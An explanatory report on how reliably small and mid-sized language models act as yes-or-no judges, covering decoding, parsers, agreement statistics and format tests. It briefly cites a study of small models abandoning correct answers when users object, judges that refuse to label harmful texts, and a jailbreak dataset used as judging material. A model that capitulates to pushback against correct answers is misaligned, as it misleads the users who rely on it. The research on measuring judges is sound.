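# How reliably small and mid-sized language models act as yes-or-no judges

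## How a chat model becomes a yes-or-no judge

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. A chat model is a language model trained further to respond to requests. People use chat models as judges by sending them texts with an instruction to label each one, and a program then counts the labels. This is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) used such judges to look for harmful advice and personal data in other models' answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes management researchers who use chat models to label business plans and company disclosures. Often the instruction allows only two labels, such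 as yes and no, and the published result is a count, such as 83 percent of the answers correct.

Biskupski and Kleber treat each pairing of a model and a prompt as a separate judge. The definition should also include the text-generation settings and the program that extracts the label from the model's output, because changing either can change the label even when the model and prompt stay the same.

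Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of chat models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chat assistants on open-ended questions, which have no answer key, but human ratings were slow and expensive. So they had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, pick the better of two answers. It agreed with humans more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

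GPT-4 ran only on its owner's servers. Many users would rather run the judge themselves, which in practice means using a smaller model. Size is usually measured in parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Here, "small" means under 10 billion parameters and "mid-sized" means 10 to 70 billion. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) lists the complaints about proprietary judges: users pay for every item, the texts leave the local network, and the provider can change the model version without notice. The paper's 16 judges, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each ran on one or two graphics processors.

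### From template to verdict

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges and printed every instruction it used. One instruction reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." The statement to be judged comes next. It might be, for example, the false claim that goldfish forget everything after three seconds.

First, software puts the goldfish statement into the template's empty slot, leaving the instruction unchanged. It then wraps the filled template in the model's own chat format, which marks where the user's message starts and where the reply should begin.

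Next the software cuts this text into tokens, the units the model works with. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the model turns the sequence into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This step isn't random, so the same model, given the same tokens under the same numerical conditions, produces the same scores.

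For the goldfish item, "YES" and "NO" should now be far more probable than any other reply, largely because of instruction tuning, the extra training on requests and suitable replies that turns a plain model into a chat model. A plain model has learned only to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a plain model, with Vicuna-13B, which they had made from it by further training on conversations. When asked how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B produced a list that kept repeating the phrase "increasing the money supply".

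The software then chooses a token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token, while sampling draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores. Either way, the software appends the token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a stop signal or the output reaches a length limit. Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed every judge 1,024 tokens, because a judge that opens with a few polite words can hit a tight limit before it reaches the verdict.

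The last step is the parser, the program that maps the output to yes, no or undefined. An output of "NO" is easy to map, but the model may instead produce a sentence about goldfish research. Laddha and colleagues, whose labels are "Correct" and "Incorrect", use a parser that tries six patterns in order. It looks first for a verdict in a box. If the first five patterns fail, it takes the last occurrence of either word anywhere in the text, ignoring the "correct" inside "incorrect". This last rule turns "I cannot tell whether this is correct" into a verdict of Correct. The parser in *JudgeSense* is strict and treats any output it cannot map as malformed.

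### Temperature and the one-token verdict

When a judge answers in a single token, a short formula describes its behaviour. To turn raw scores into probabilities, the decoder divides each score by a number T, the temperature, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they add up to one. If only YES and NO are in play, everything except the difference between their two scores cancels out. Write m for the score of YES minus the score of NO. Then

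p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)).

The chance that sampling returns the higher-scoring label depends only on the ratio of the margin m to the temperature T, so doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving the margin. The table gives this chance.

| Margin between the labels | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 4 | >99.9% | 98% | 88% |

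If NO leads by 1 on the goldfish item, a judge at temperature 1 calls the myth correct in about 27 out of 100 runs. If NO leads by 4, this happens in about 2 out of 100.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software decodes greedily instead. Many users choose this setting for repeatability, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains that rescaling the scores doesn't change their order. A model that scores YES above NO for the goldfish statement is therefore wrong every time at T = 0. The setting also doesn't guarantee identical runs. Hydari and Iqbal note that how a server batches requests can shift the probabilities slightly, which is enough to change the verdict when the margin is close to zero.

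The formula also assumes one token per label. Real vocabularies hold several, such as "YES" and "Yes", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict. When a verdict's probability is split across tokens, greedy decoding can return the less probable verdict. For example, if "YES" and "Yes" both score 0 and "NO" scores 0.5, greedy decoding returns NO because it is the highest-scoring single token, but sampling at temperature 1 returns some form of yes 55 percent of the time.

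A bigger assumption is that the first token is a verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested this with judges that compared pairs of responses. Three judges from the Qwen3 family began with something other than a verdict on 12 to 49 percent of pairs, compared with less than 3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

### When reasoning comes first

Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Some do so because the prompt asks for it, as Biskupski and Kleber's does, and others do it unprompted. Three of the models that Laddha and colleagues tested always generate a chain of reasoning, so when output was limited to ten tokens, they reached the limit before giving a verdict. These three also needed sampling at a temperature of 0.6 to produce valid output, so users could not follow the usual advice to set the temperature to zero.

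Once there is reasoning, the formula covers only the final step. Each token of the reasoning becomes part of the text that the model scores next, so the margin m at the moment of the verdict depends on what the model has just written. The overall chance of a yes is an average over every possible reasoning text r, weighted by how likely that text is:

p(yes) = Σ P(r) × p(yes given r).

This sum has too many terms to compute. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. The only way to learn the average is to run the judge repeatedly and count its answers.

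The final token's probability can also overstate how certain the judge is. If half of the likely reasoning texts lead to a margin of +6 and the other half to −6, the verdict token has a probability above 99 percent in any single run, yet the judge returns yes in only half of the runs. A milder form of this may occur in practice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that reasoning before the verdict sharpens a judge's distribution over verdicts, and that this sharpening can do harm.

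Reasoning also costs money. Laddha and colleagues put the saving from ten-token verdicts at nearly 800-fold, the ratio between their two limits of 8,192 and 10 tokens. The actual saving is smaller, because the prompt costs the same in both cases and a reasoning judge seldom needs its full allowance. With a 300-token prompt and equal prices for input and output, the saving is only about 27-fold, even if the judge uses all 8,192 tokens. Whether reasoning improves accuracy depends on the task.

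### Counting two kinds of error

A yes-or-no judge can be wrong in two ways, and it helps to count them separately. The factuality items in *JudgeSense* come from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about popular misconceptions, and consist of 125 accurate statements and 125 inaccurate ones. An imaginary judge might do this with them:

| | Judge returns yes | Judge returns no |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is accurate (125) | 110 true positives | 15 false negatives |
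| Statement is inaccurate (125) | 30 false positives | 95 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of accurate statements that get a yes, here 110/125 or 88 percent. Specificity is the share of inaccurate statements that get a no, here 95/125 or 76 percent. Which label counts as "positive" is a convention that varies. Biskupski and Kleber, for example, treat the harmful items as positive. The table has no column for undefined outputs, which Laddha and colleagues score as errors.

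Accuracy, 82 percent in this example, can mislead when one kind of item dominates. In *SLMJURY* the judges marked solutions by two "student" models, the stronger of which solved 95 percent of one set of school mathematics problems. A program that printed "Correct" every time would have been 95 percent accurate on that student's solutions to that set. The study's top three judges also leaned towards accepting answers. Roughly 60 to 65 percent of their errors were wrong answers they had accepted, even though most of the answers they saw were right. Their specificity must therefore have been well below their sensitivity.

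### One text or two

The goldfish judge labels a single text, while a pairwise judge chooses between two, as GPT-4 did in 2023. Much of the research on judges concerns pairwise judging. Zheng and colleagues noted that a drawback of pairwise judging is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, while a judge given one answer at a time may miss small differences between answers.

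Pairwise judging has its own problem, position bias, which is a tendency to prefer the answer in a particular position. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question and had models judge them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24 percent. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.

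The formula for the one-token verdict suggests why position bias affects close calls most. Let d be the better answer's score advantage from its content, and b the bonus an answer gets for being placed first. The margin in favour of the first position is b + d when the better answer comes first and b − d when it comes second. If b is larger than d, both margins are positive, and greedy decoding picks the first position both times. This is only a sketch, since the bonus may vary in a real model. It fits an earlier study of twelve judges, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, which found that position bias was strongest when the two candidates were close in quality.

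A judge of single texts can have a similar constant in its scores that biases it towards yes, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. When a judge compares two texts, an evaluator can swap their order and discard the verdicts that change, but a single text has no order to swap. Applying pairwise findings to yes-or-no labels therefore requires some care.

### Readable, stable, correct

Anyone who relies on such labels has to check whether the parser can read a verdict, whether the verdict stays the same when the judge runs again or someone rewords the instruction, and whether the verdict is right. A judge can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. With a ten-token limit, Laddha and colleagues got a readable verdict from LLaMA-3.2-1B 94 percent of the time and a correct one 43 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

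Stability and correctness are easy to confuse because both are measured as agreement between two sets of labels. Camuffo and colleagues, who treat the model as a measuring instrument, call reliability a prerequisite for validity because an instrument that gives a different reading each time cannot be measuring well. But a reliable instrument can still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency under swapped positions from 65 to 77.5 percent by adding worked examples to the prompt, then left the examples out of their main experiments, partly because they could not tell whether the more consistent judge was more accurate. The stability score in *JudgeSense* deliberately does not measure correctness, so a judge that calls every myth true under both wordings gets a perfect 1.0.

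## How consistency is measured

Suppose someone runs the goldfish judge many times with the same prompt, and each run independently returns yes with probability p. Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1−p). Another measure of instability is the share of runs that differ from the most common label, which is min(p, 1−p). At p = 0.9, two runs disagree 18 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of runs differ from the majority.

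### What a flip rate counts

Researchers use "flip rate" for both numbers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and defined the flip rate as the share of runs outside the majority. The average was 13.6 percent, which the paper glosses as roughly one evaluation in seven changing on a rerun. That gloss fits the other definition. With two labels, an average of 13.6 percent outside the majority could mean that anything from 13.6 to 23.5 percent of reruns change the verdict. The low end applies if a few items are coin flips and the rest never move, and the high end if every item is equally unstable. (Yagubyan's judges could also declare a tie, which is how one question reached a flip rate of 56 percent. With two labels the maximum is 50.)

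Another measure is the number of items whose verdict changes at least once in N runs. If a model answers yes to an item with probability p, the probability that its verdict changes is 1 − p^N − (1−p)^N. This grows with every extra run, so the count is hard to interpret without N.

| Probability of yes | Two runs disagree | A run falls outside the majority | At least one change in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
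| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

With few runs, the majority measure also comes out too low. An item at p = 0.5 splits 3–0 in a quarter of three-run trials and 2–1 in the rest, so the average share outside the majority is 0.25, half the true value. Counting the pairs of runs that disagree avoids this problem. Two of the three pairs disagree in a 2–1 split and none do in a 3–0 split, so the average is 0.5, which is correct.

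Percent agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of items on which two sets of verdicts match. This report calls it repeat agreement when the verdicts come from two runs of the same prompt, and it equals one minus the disagreement rate. Requiring more than two runs to match gives a lower figure. In one test in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), Qwen 3 returned the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3 percent of items. If there were only two labels, every other item would split 2–1, so one of its three pairs of runs would agree, and average agreement between two runs would be 74 percent.

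*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a "position flip rate", the share of items whose verdict changes when two answers swap places. This rate mixes random variation with position bias.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is hard to interpret when one label dominates. Say that two runs each return yes on 95 of 100 items and agree on 92. Each run has five noes, so the eight disagreements must divide evenly:

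| | Second run: yes | Second run: no |
|---|---|---|
| First run: yes | 91 | 4 |
| First run: no | 4 | 1 |

An agreement of 0.92 looks good, but the second run rejected only one of the five items that the first run rejected. Cohen's kappa takes this into account. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement to expect if each run kept its overall shares of yes and no but handed the labels out at random. Then

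κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_e = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so κ = 0.015/0.095, or about 0.16. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. If each run had returned 50 yeses and the runs had still agreed on 92 items, p_e would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.84.

The count is 95 in both runs, so the 0.16 doesn't matter to someone who needs only the count. It does matter for identifying the five texts that failed, because the two runs give largely different lists.

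A chance-corrected coefficient can be low even when raters rarely disagree. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far chat models had come in recognising a user's delusions. The coefficient reached 0.84 for one model and fell below zero for four others, even though the raters agreed most on those four. Those models never left the lowest stage, so the labels barely varied. This made the agreement expected by chance so high that a few disagreements pushed the coefficient below zero.

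When the two labels are equally common, p_e is 0.5 and κ is twice the agreement rate minus one. The two judges in Yagubyan's study agreed on 76 percent of questions, which gives a κ of 0.52, close to the reported 0.51.

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human labels and found that raw agreement exceeded κ by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. They attribute the gap to the balance of the three labels in MT-Bench, which they say raises chance agreement, but balance lowers it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement (p_e) is one third, and a raw agreement of 0.85 gives a κ of 0.78, far above the value of about 0.48 that they report. A more likely explanation is that their raw agreement leaves out items that humans called ties, while their κ seems to include them. The gap between the two figures shows the effect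 of chance agreement only if both cover the same items.

### Several runs and missing verdicts

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two runs. Here p_o is the share of pairs of runs that agree on an item, averaged over all items, and p_e is the sum of the squared shares of the labels in the pooled verdicts from all runs. The formula for κ is unchanged. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) used Fleiss' kappa on five runs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which labelled texts for 11 distorted patterns of thinking. The study treated each pattern as a separate present-or-absent task and averaged the 11 coefficients. Such an average can be high even if the model assigns one rare label almost at random.

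Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the observed share of disagreeing pairs, and D_e is the share expected when drawing two verdicts at random from all verdicts. The example above has 190 yeses and 10 noes, so D_e = 2 × 190 × 10 / (200 × 199), or 0.0955. With D_o = 0.08, α is 0.162, while κ is 0.158. The two are only approximately equal for two raters and unordered labels, although Norman and colleagues write that they coincide.

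Alpha can also handle ordered ratings and missing values. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) cites the tolerance of missing values as a reason to use alpha for language-model output. However, an item with fewer than two readable verdicts contributes nothing to alpha, so if parse failures fall mainly on difficult items, alpha mostly measures agreement on the easy ones.

Parse failures do cluster on particular questions. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, mark 210 short answers to 15 science questions against ten-element checklists. The output failed to parse for 30 answers, all from three questions, and two of those questions dropped out of the analysis. Bellibatlu and colleagues count malformed outputs as disagreements but exclude refusals, because a provider that blocks a request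 has not produced a verdict. Treating refusal as a third label would be worse, because a judge that refused everything would then agree with itself perfectly.

### Perfectly stable and useless

A judge that always answers yes never flips, but its count is 100 percent for any set of texts. Its acceptance gap, the rate of yes on true positives minus the rate on true negatives, is zero.

For a judge that always returns yes, observed and expected agreement are both 1, so kappa becomes 0/0 and the failure is at least visible. Bellibatlu and colleagues also report the entropy of each judge's verdicts, −Σ s_k log₂ s_k, where s_k is the share of verdicts with label k. Entropy is 0 bits for a judge that always returns yes and 1 bit for an even split. None of their judges came close to 0.

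These checks catch only judges that give nearly every statement the same answer. A judge that returned yes for every statement of more than twelve words and no for the rest would pass. If half the statements were that long, its entropy would be 1 bit, and two runs would agree with a κ of 1. Position can have a similar effect in practice. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable and also the most position-biased of their 21 judges.

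### Separating rewording from noise

A model may change its verdict even when the instruction stays the same. To separate this from the effect of rewording, Bellibatlu and colleagues send each wording twice. They measure paraphrase agreement, the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings, and subtract repeat agreement, the share that get the same verdict when the same wording is sent again.

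For one item, let p_k be the probability of label k under wording A and q_k its probability under wording B. If runs are independent, two runs with different wordings agree with probability Σ p_k q_k. Two runs of wording A agree with probability Σ p_k², and two runs of wording B with probability Σ q_k². Subtracting the average of these two from the paraphrase agreement gives

Σ p_k q_k − ½(Σ p_k² + Σ q_k²) = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²,

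because (p_k − q_k)² expands to p_k² − 2p_k q_k + q_k². The study's figure is the average of this quantity over items.

Suppose the judge returns yes to the goldfish statement with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.7 under the other. Paraphrase agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Repeat agreement is 0.82 for the first wording and 0.58 for the second, or 0.70 on average. Paraphrase agreement minus average repeat agreement is therefore −0.04. Answers differ 34 percent of the time between wordings, but they also differ an average of 30 percent of the time when the same wording is repeated, so most of the instability is not caused by the rewording.

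Both wordings need to be repeated, because the difference depends on which one is used as the baseline. Using only the 0.9 wording would give 0.66 − 0.82 = −0.16. Using only the 0.7 wording would give 0.66 − 0.58 = +0.08, which would wrongly suggest that rewording made the judge more consistent. The model must also generate a new response for each repeat. If the provider returns a stored copy of the first response, repeat agreement is 1 and the difference becomes −0.34.

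By the formula, the true difference can never be positive, and it is zero only if both wordings give identical probabilities for every item, which two different token sequences will almost never do. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a null hypothesis of exactly zero is therefore false before anyone collects data, and rejecting it mostly shows that the sample was large enough. They ask instead whether the loss exceeds 0.02, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results.

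For two labels, the formula reduces to −(p − q)², where p and q are now the two probabilities of yes. A loss of 0.02 could come from a shift of 14 percentage points on every item, or from a complete reversal on two items in a hundred. Because of the square, a shift of 5 points on every item produces a loss of only 0.0025, but if all the shifts go the same way, they move the final count by 5 points. A user who cares about the count should compare the two yes-rates as well.

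Temperature also affects the measure. Suppose an item's margin in favour of YES is +0.5 under one wording and −0.5 under the other. With greedy decoding, the verdict reverses every time, so agreement between wordings minus repeat agreement is −1. At temperature 1, the probabilities of YES are 0.62 and 0.38, repeat agreement is only 0.53, and the difference shrinks to −0.06. The rewording has the same effect on the scores in both cases, but random sampling hides most of it at temperature 1. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret any result with repeat agreement below 0.90.

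Greedy decoding can also hide an effect. If rewording lowers the margin from 4 to 1, the greedy verdict stays yes and the difference is zero, while at temperature 1 the difference is again about −0.06. Results at temperature zero measure how often rewording changes a verdict, but not how many verdicts it brings close to changing.

### Item response models

Agreement figures combine the judge's behaviour with the difficulty of the texts. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, tries to separate the two. In an exam it estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, put the judged text in the student's place and the prompt in the question's place. For two labels their model is

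P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the text's quality on a hidden scale. The threshold b is the quality at which a prompt gets yes half the time, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the probability of yes rises around that point. The curve has the same shape as the one for a one-token verdict, with a(θ − b) in place of the margin divided by the temperature.

With a = 2, raising the threshold from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers the chance of a yes from 73 to 27 percent for a text at θ = 0, but only from 99 to 95 percent for a text at θ = 2. A small change to a prompt can therefore flip the verdicts on borderline texts while hardly affecting those on clear ones.

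Choi and colleagues ran seven judges at temperature zero on an original prompt and three variants, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each variant has its own a and b, while θ stays the same for a given text. The first phase uses no human labels and tests only the judge's own consistency. It checks how much the spread of θ among texts with the same rating varies from one prompt to another. It also computes marginal reliability,

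ρ = variance of the estimated θ / (variance of the estimated θ + average uncertainty of each estimate),

and requires it to be at least 0.7. The second phase compares the judge's estimates of θ with estimates from human ratings, and is meant only for judges that pass the first. The order helps with diagnosis. If a judge fails the first phase, its disagreements with people may be noise. If it passes and still disagrees with people, it is applying a different standard consistently.

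The 0.7 requirement for ρ is harder to defend. On the yes-or-no question of whether a dialogue reply was understandable, all seven judges had a ρ between 0.34 and 0.53. Choi and colleagues take a low ρ as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that ρ also depends on how much the texts differ. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even an excellent judge would have had little variation to detect, and it would be unsurprising that all seven fell below 0.7.

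The number of labels also matters. When Choi and colleagues replaced three-point scales with five-point scales for three other criteria, the same models all reached at least 0.90. A yes-or-no answer provides less information about each text, so a judge may miss the 0.7 mark for reasons unrelated to its ability.

The second phase's two measures compare the range and distribution of quality estimates but don't match them text by text, so a judge that ranked the texts in reverse order could do well on both. The paper's separate text-by-text correlations with human ratings were only 0.2 to 0.5 on the language tasks.

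The threshold b, which represents severity, may be the most useful part of such a model for anyone who counts verdicts. Correlations don't measure severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges marked essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below. If those scores decided who passed, the number of passes would differ greatly from judge to judge.

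### What only labelled items can show

Reversing all of a judge's yes-or-no answers does not change its flip rates, agreement coefficients, entropies or rewording measure. The first phase of the item response analysis also gives the same result, except that the quality scale is reversed. But a judge that was right on 92 percent of items would be right on 8 percent after the reversal.

Disagreement between runs can reveal a judge's mistakes even without labels. When two runs disagree on an item with one correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 8 percent of items, at least 4 percent of their combined verdicts are wrong. The error rate could be much higher, because both runs may give the same wrong answer.

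Zhu shows that a reliability figure can easily reflect the answers being judged instead of the judge. KR-20, a coefficient from exam research, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for the correct labels, which contain no errors. In a simulation with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72 percent, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

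Rewording the instruction can show whether verdicts depend on the wording, even without labels. To measure how often the judge is wrong, and in which direction, researchers need items with known answers. Zhu wrote the test answers to include or omit particular checklist elements, so the correct label was always known. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly rejected 0.1 percent of the elements that were present and wrongly accepted 10.4 percent of those that were absent.

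## Tests of output format: how often no verdict can be read

Error rates can cover only the outputs in which a parser finds a verdict. The rest are parse failures, which range from almost none to nearly all of a model's outputs, depending on the model, the task and the prompt.

### Kinds of unreadable output

The table gives a sample of each common kind of failure. Only "somewhat_similar" comes from a real judge, and the other samples are invented.

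| Failure | What the judge has to decide | Sample output |
|---|---|---|
| No label | Is the goldfish statement correct? | Goldfish memory is a popular subject for experiments. |
| Label outside the allowed set | Are two statements similar or not_similar? | somewhat_similar |
| Conflicting labels | Is the goldfish statement correct? | YES. But goldfish can learn to press a lever, so NO. |
| Malformed JSON | Is this answer harmful? | {"explanation": "It warns against theft", "answer": "not_harmful" |
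| Text cut off by the token limit | Is the goldfish statement correct? | Many people believe this, but experiments on goldfish |
| Refusal | Is this answer harmful? | I can't help with requests about weapons. |
| Doing the task instead of judging it | Is this solution of 3x + 4 = 25 correct? | Subtract 4 from both sides and divide by 3, so x = 7. |

JSON is a standard text format that puts named fields inside braces, and the sample lacks its closing brace.

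It helps to record these failures separately, because they have different remedies. A higher token limit can fix answers that were cut off, but not refusals. A tolerant parser can supply a missing brace, but not a missing label. The label "somewhat_similar" is harder to deal with, because it suggests that neither allowed label fits the item well. Biskupski and Kleber got it from GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral-NeMo 12B under prompts that allowed only two labels. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that doesn't fit the required format, would have produced a valid label and hidden the poor fit.

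Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, had models sort threats to 5G mobile networks into six categories, such as spoofing and tampering, and read every output by hand. They marked an output invalid if it explained why a threat was spoofing but then labelled the threat tampering, although most parsers would have accepted that output. Biskupski and Kleber found similar contradictions in the outputs of Qwen2.5 7B, but treated them as poor explanations and kept the verdicts. Failure rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

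Pourhanifeh and colleagues found no evidence that unreadable outputs indicate that a judge is in doubt. None of their eight models ever replied that it could not determine the category.

### When the parser reads the wrong label

All these failures produce missing verdicts, which a program can count. A parser can also return the wrong label, and that error is not included in that count.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied how often small models abandon a right answer when a user objects. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each final answer CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first run produced 190 CORRECT verdicts, 10 RETRACTED, and no INCORRECT or UNCLEAR. In the same run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 100 percent on its initial answers to trivia questions. Aamir and Bin Adil knew these figures were impossible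 because they had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer.

The parser searched each output for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", every rejection was recorded as an acceptance. The fix was to match whole words only and to test for "INCORRECT" first.

The usual checks would have missed this bug. All 200 outputs had a readable verdict, so the parse failure rate was zero. A rerun wouldn't have revealed it either, because a verdict that changed from CORRECT to INCORRECT would still have counted as CORRECT. The researchers found the bug by comparing the verdict counts with what they already knew about the answers.

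The same thing can happen with any pair of labels in which one contains the other, such as "harmful" and "not_harmful", which Biskupski and Kleber used. Whole-word matching usually separates these two labels, because most pattern-matching software treats the underscore as part of the word. But it still finds "harmful" in "not harmful", written with a space. YES and NO can also be misread, since a plain search for "no" matches "know" and "not".

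Other silent errors come from matching an extracted answer to the expected one. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on 15 standard benchmarks and asked each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. The models were answering test questions rather than judging, but judges often use the same kind of format and parser. The researchers compared the parser's scores with those of a larger model, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5 percent of a sample.

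On multiple-choice questions, the parser underestimated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points. Outputs it could not parse accounted for only 0.5 points, and the other 23.3 came from answers it extracted but failed to match to the right option. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues say such mismatches often arise when a model follows the format but adds too many words.

They also trained a small classifier to decide whether an answer matched the reference. On multiple-choice questions, the parser alone agreed with the larger model's labels 88.8 percent of the time. Using the classifier only when parsing failed raised agreement to 90.5 percent, while using it on every output raised agreement to 97.7 percent. Fixing only the parsing failures therefore achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement.

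A parser that only has to tell yes from no should make fewer such mistakes. Researchers can check this by comparing a random sample of outputs, including those that parsed without trouble, with the labels the parser extracted.

### A format test of 37 chat models

Biskupski and Kleber directly tested how well judges follow an output format, using 30 open models of up to 70 billion parameters and seven proprietary ones. The judges had to decide whether answers could harm a brand's reputation. For the format test, they used only 15 answers, chosen because they contained nothing offensive that might provoke a refusal. Biskupski and Kleber set the temperature to 0.5 so that the outputs would vary, and checked only the format, not whether the verdicts were right.

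They tried four formats:

- an explanation followed by the verdict at the very end
- the verdict in double square brackets, anywhere in the output
- a JSON object, with other text allowed around it
- a JSON object and nothing else.

Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters were mostly reliable when asked to use brackets or to include JSON within other text. Only a few consistently returned JSON alone. Asking for the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results. A parser that searches the output for a JSON object can therefore read many responses that one accepting only JSON would reject.

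For the rest of the study, Biskupski and Kleber used JSON with other text allowed, and kept only models that produced it in at least 90 percent of outputs. Thirty models passed. The seven that failed all had 3 billion parameters or fewer, but size alone didn't determine the result, since Qwen2.5 1.5B passed and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B failed. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put stray spaces in field names, so Biskupski and Kleber, who did not want to lose a leading model so early, changed their parser to tolerate these errors. Passing therefore depended partly on the parser, and some of the rejected models might have passed with similar changes.

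Fifteen items are also too few to apply a 90 percent cutoff precisely. If each model judged each item once, it could fail on at most one item and still pass. A model that fails on 20 percent of items in the long run would then pass about one time in six.

The next stage tested correctness and cut the 30 models to 12. Most of the removed models had too low an F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged texts that should be flagged with the share of texts that should be flagged and are. Models with up to 9 billion parameters needed at least 0.85, and larger ones needed more than 0.9. A few others were too slow, and three OpenAI reasoning models were removed because the provider's content filters blocked the texts they were supposed to judge.

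Most of the 12 remaining models followed the format about 99 percent of the time across all eight datasets. The main exception was a set of jailbreak attempts, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. With the longest of the three remaining prompts, the models with up to 32 billion parameters followed the format on only 74 to 85 percent of these items. This prompt is labeled chain-of-thought in the study, a term for prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. But all three prompts asked for an explanation before the verdict, and the longest differed from the next longest by adding worked examples.

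The jailbreak set has only 34 items, so the drop amounts to five to nine unreadable outputs per model. The items are also unusual in that each contains two questions and two answers, and some include long runs of stray quotation marks and brackets. The judge is instructed to mention the relevant parts of the answer in its explanation, and one copied quotation mark can make the JSON invalid. This may explain some of the failures, though Biskupski and Kleber did not test it.

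Refusals followed a different pattern. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open model in the study, refused most often, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the Gemini models also refused at times. They refused to judge harmful texts, especially under the shortest prompt. The 15-item test could not have predicted these refusals, because Biskupski and Kleber had chosen inoffensive texts for it.

They then ran the 12 models five times on every dataset with each of the three prompts, at temperature 0. Percent agreement across the five runs was at least 95.54 percent for every pairing of model and prompt. Smaller models such as Gemma2 9B were slightly more consistent than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. These figures come from judges that had already passed tests of format and correctness, run at the temperature most likely to produce identical results, so they are weak evidence of how consistent the 25 eliminated models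 would be.

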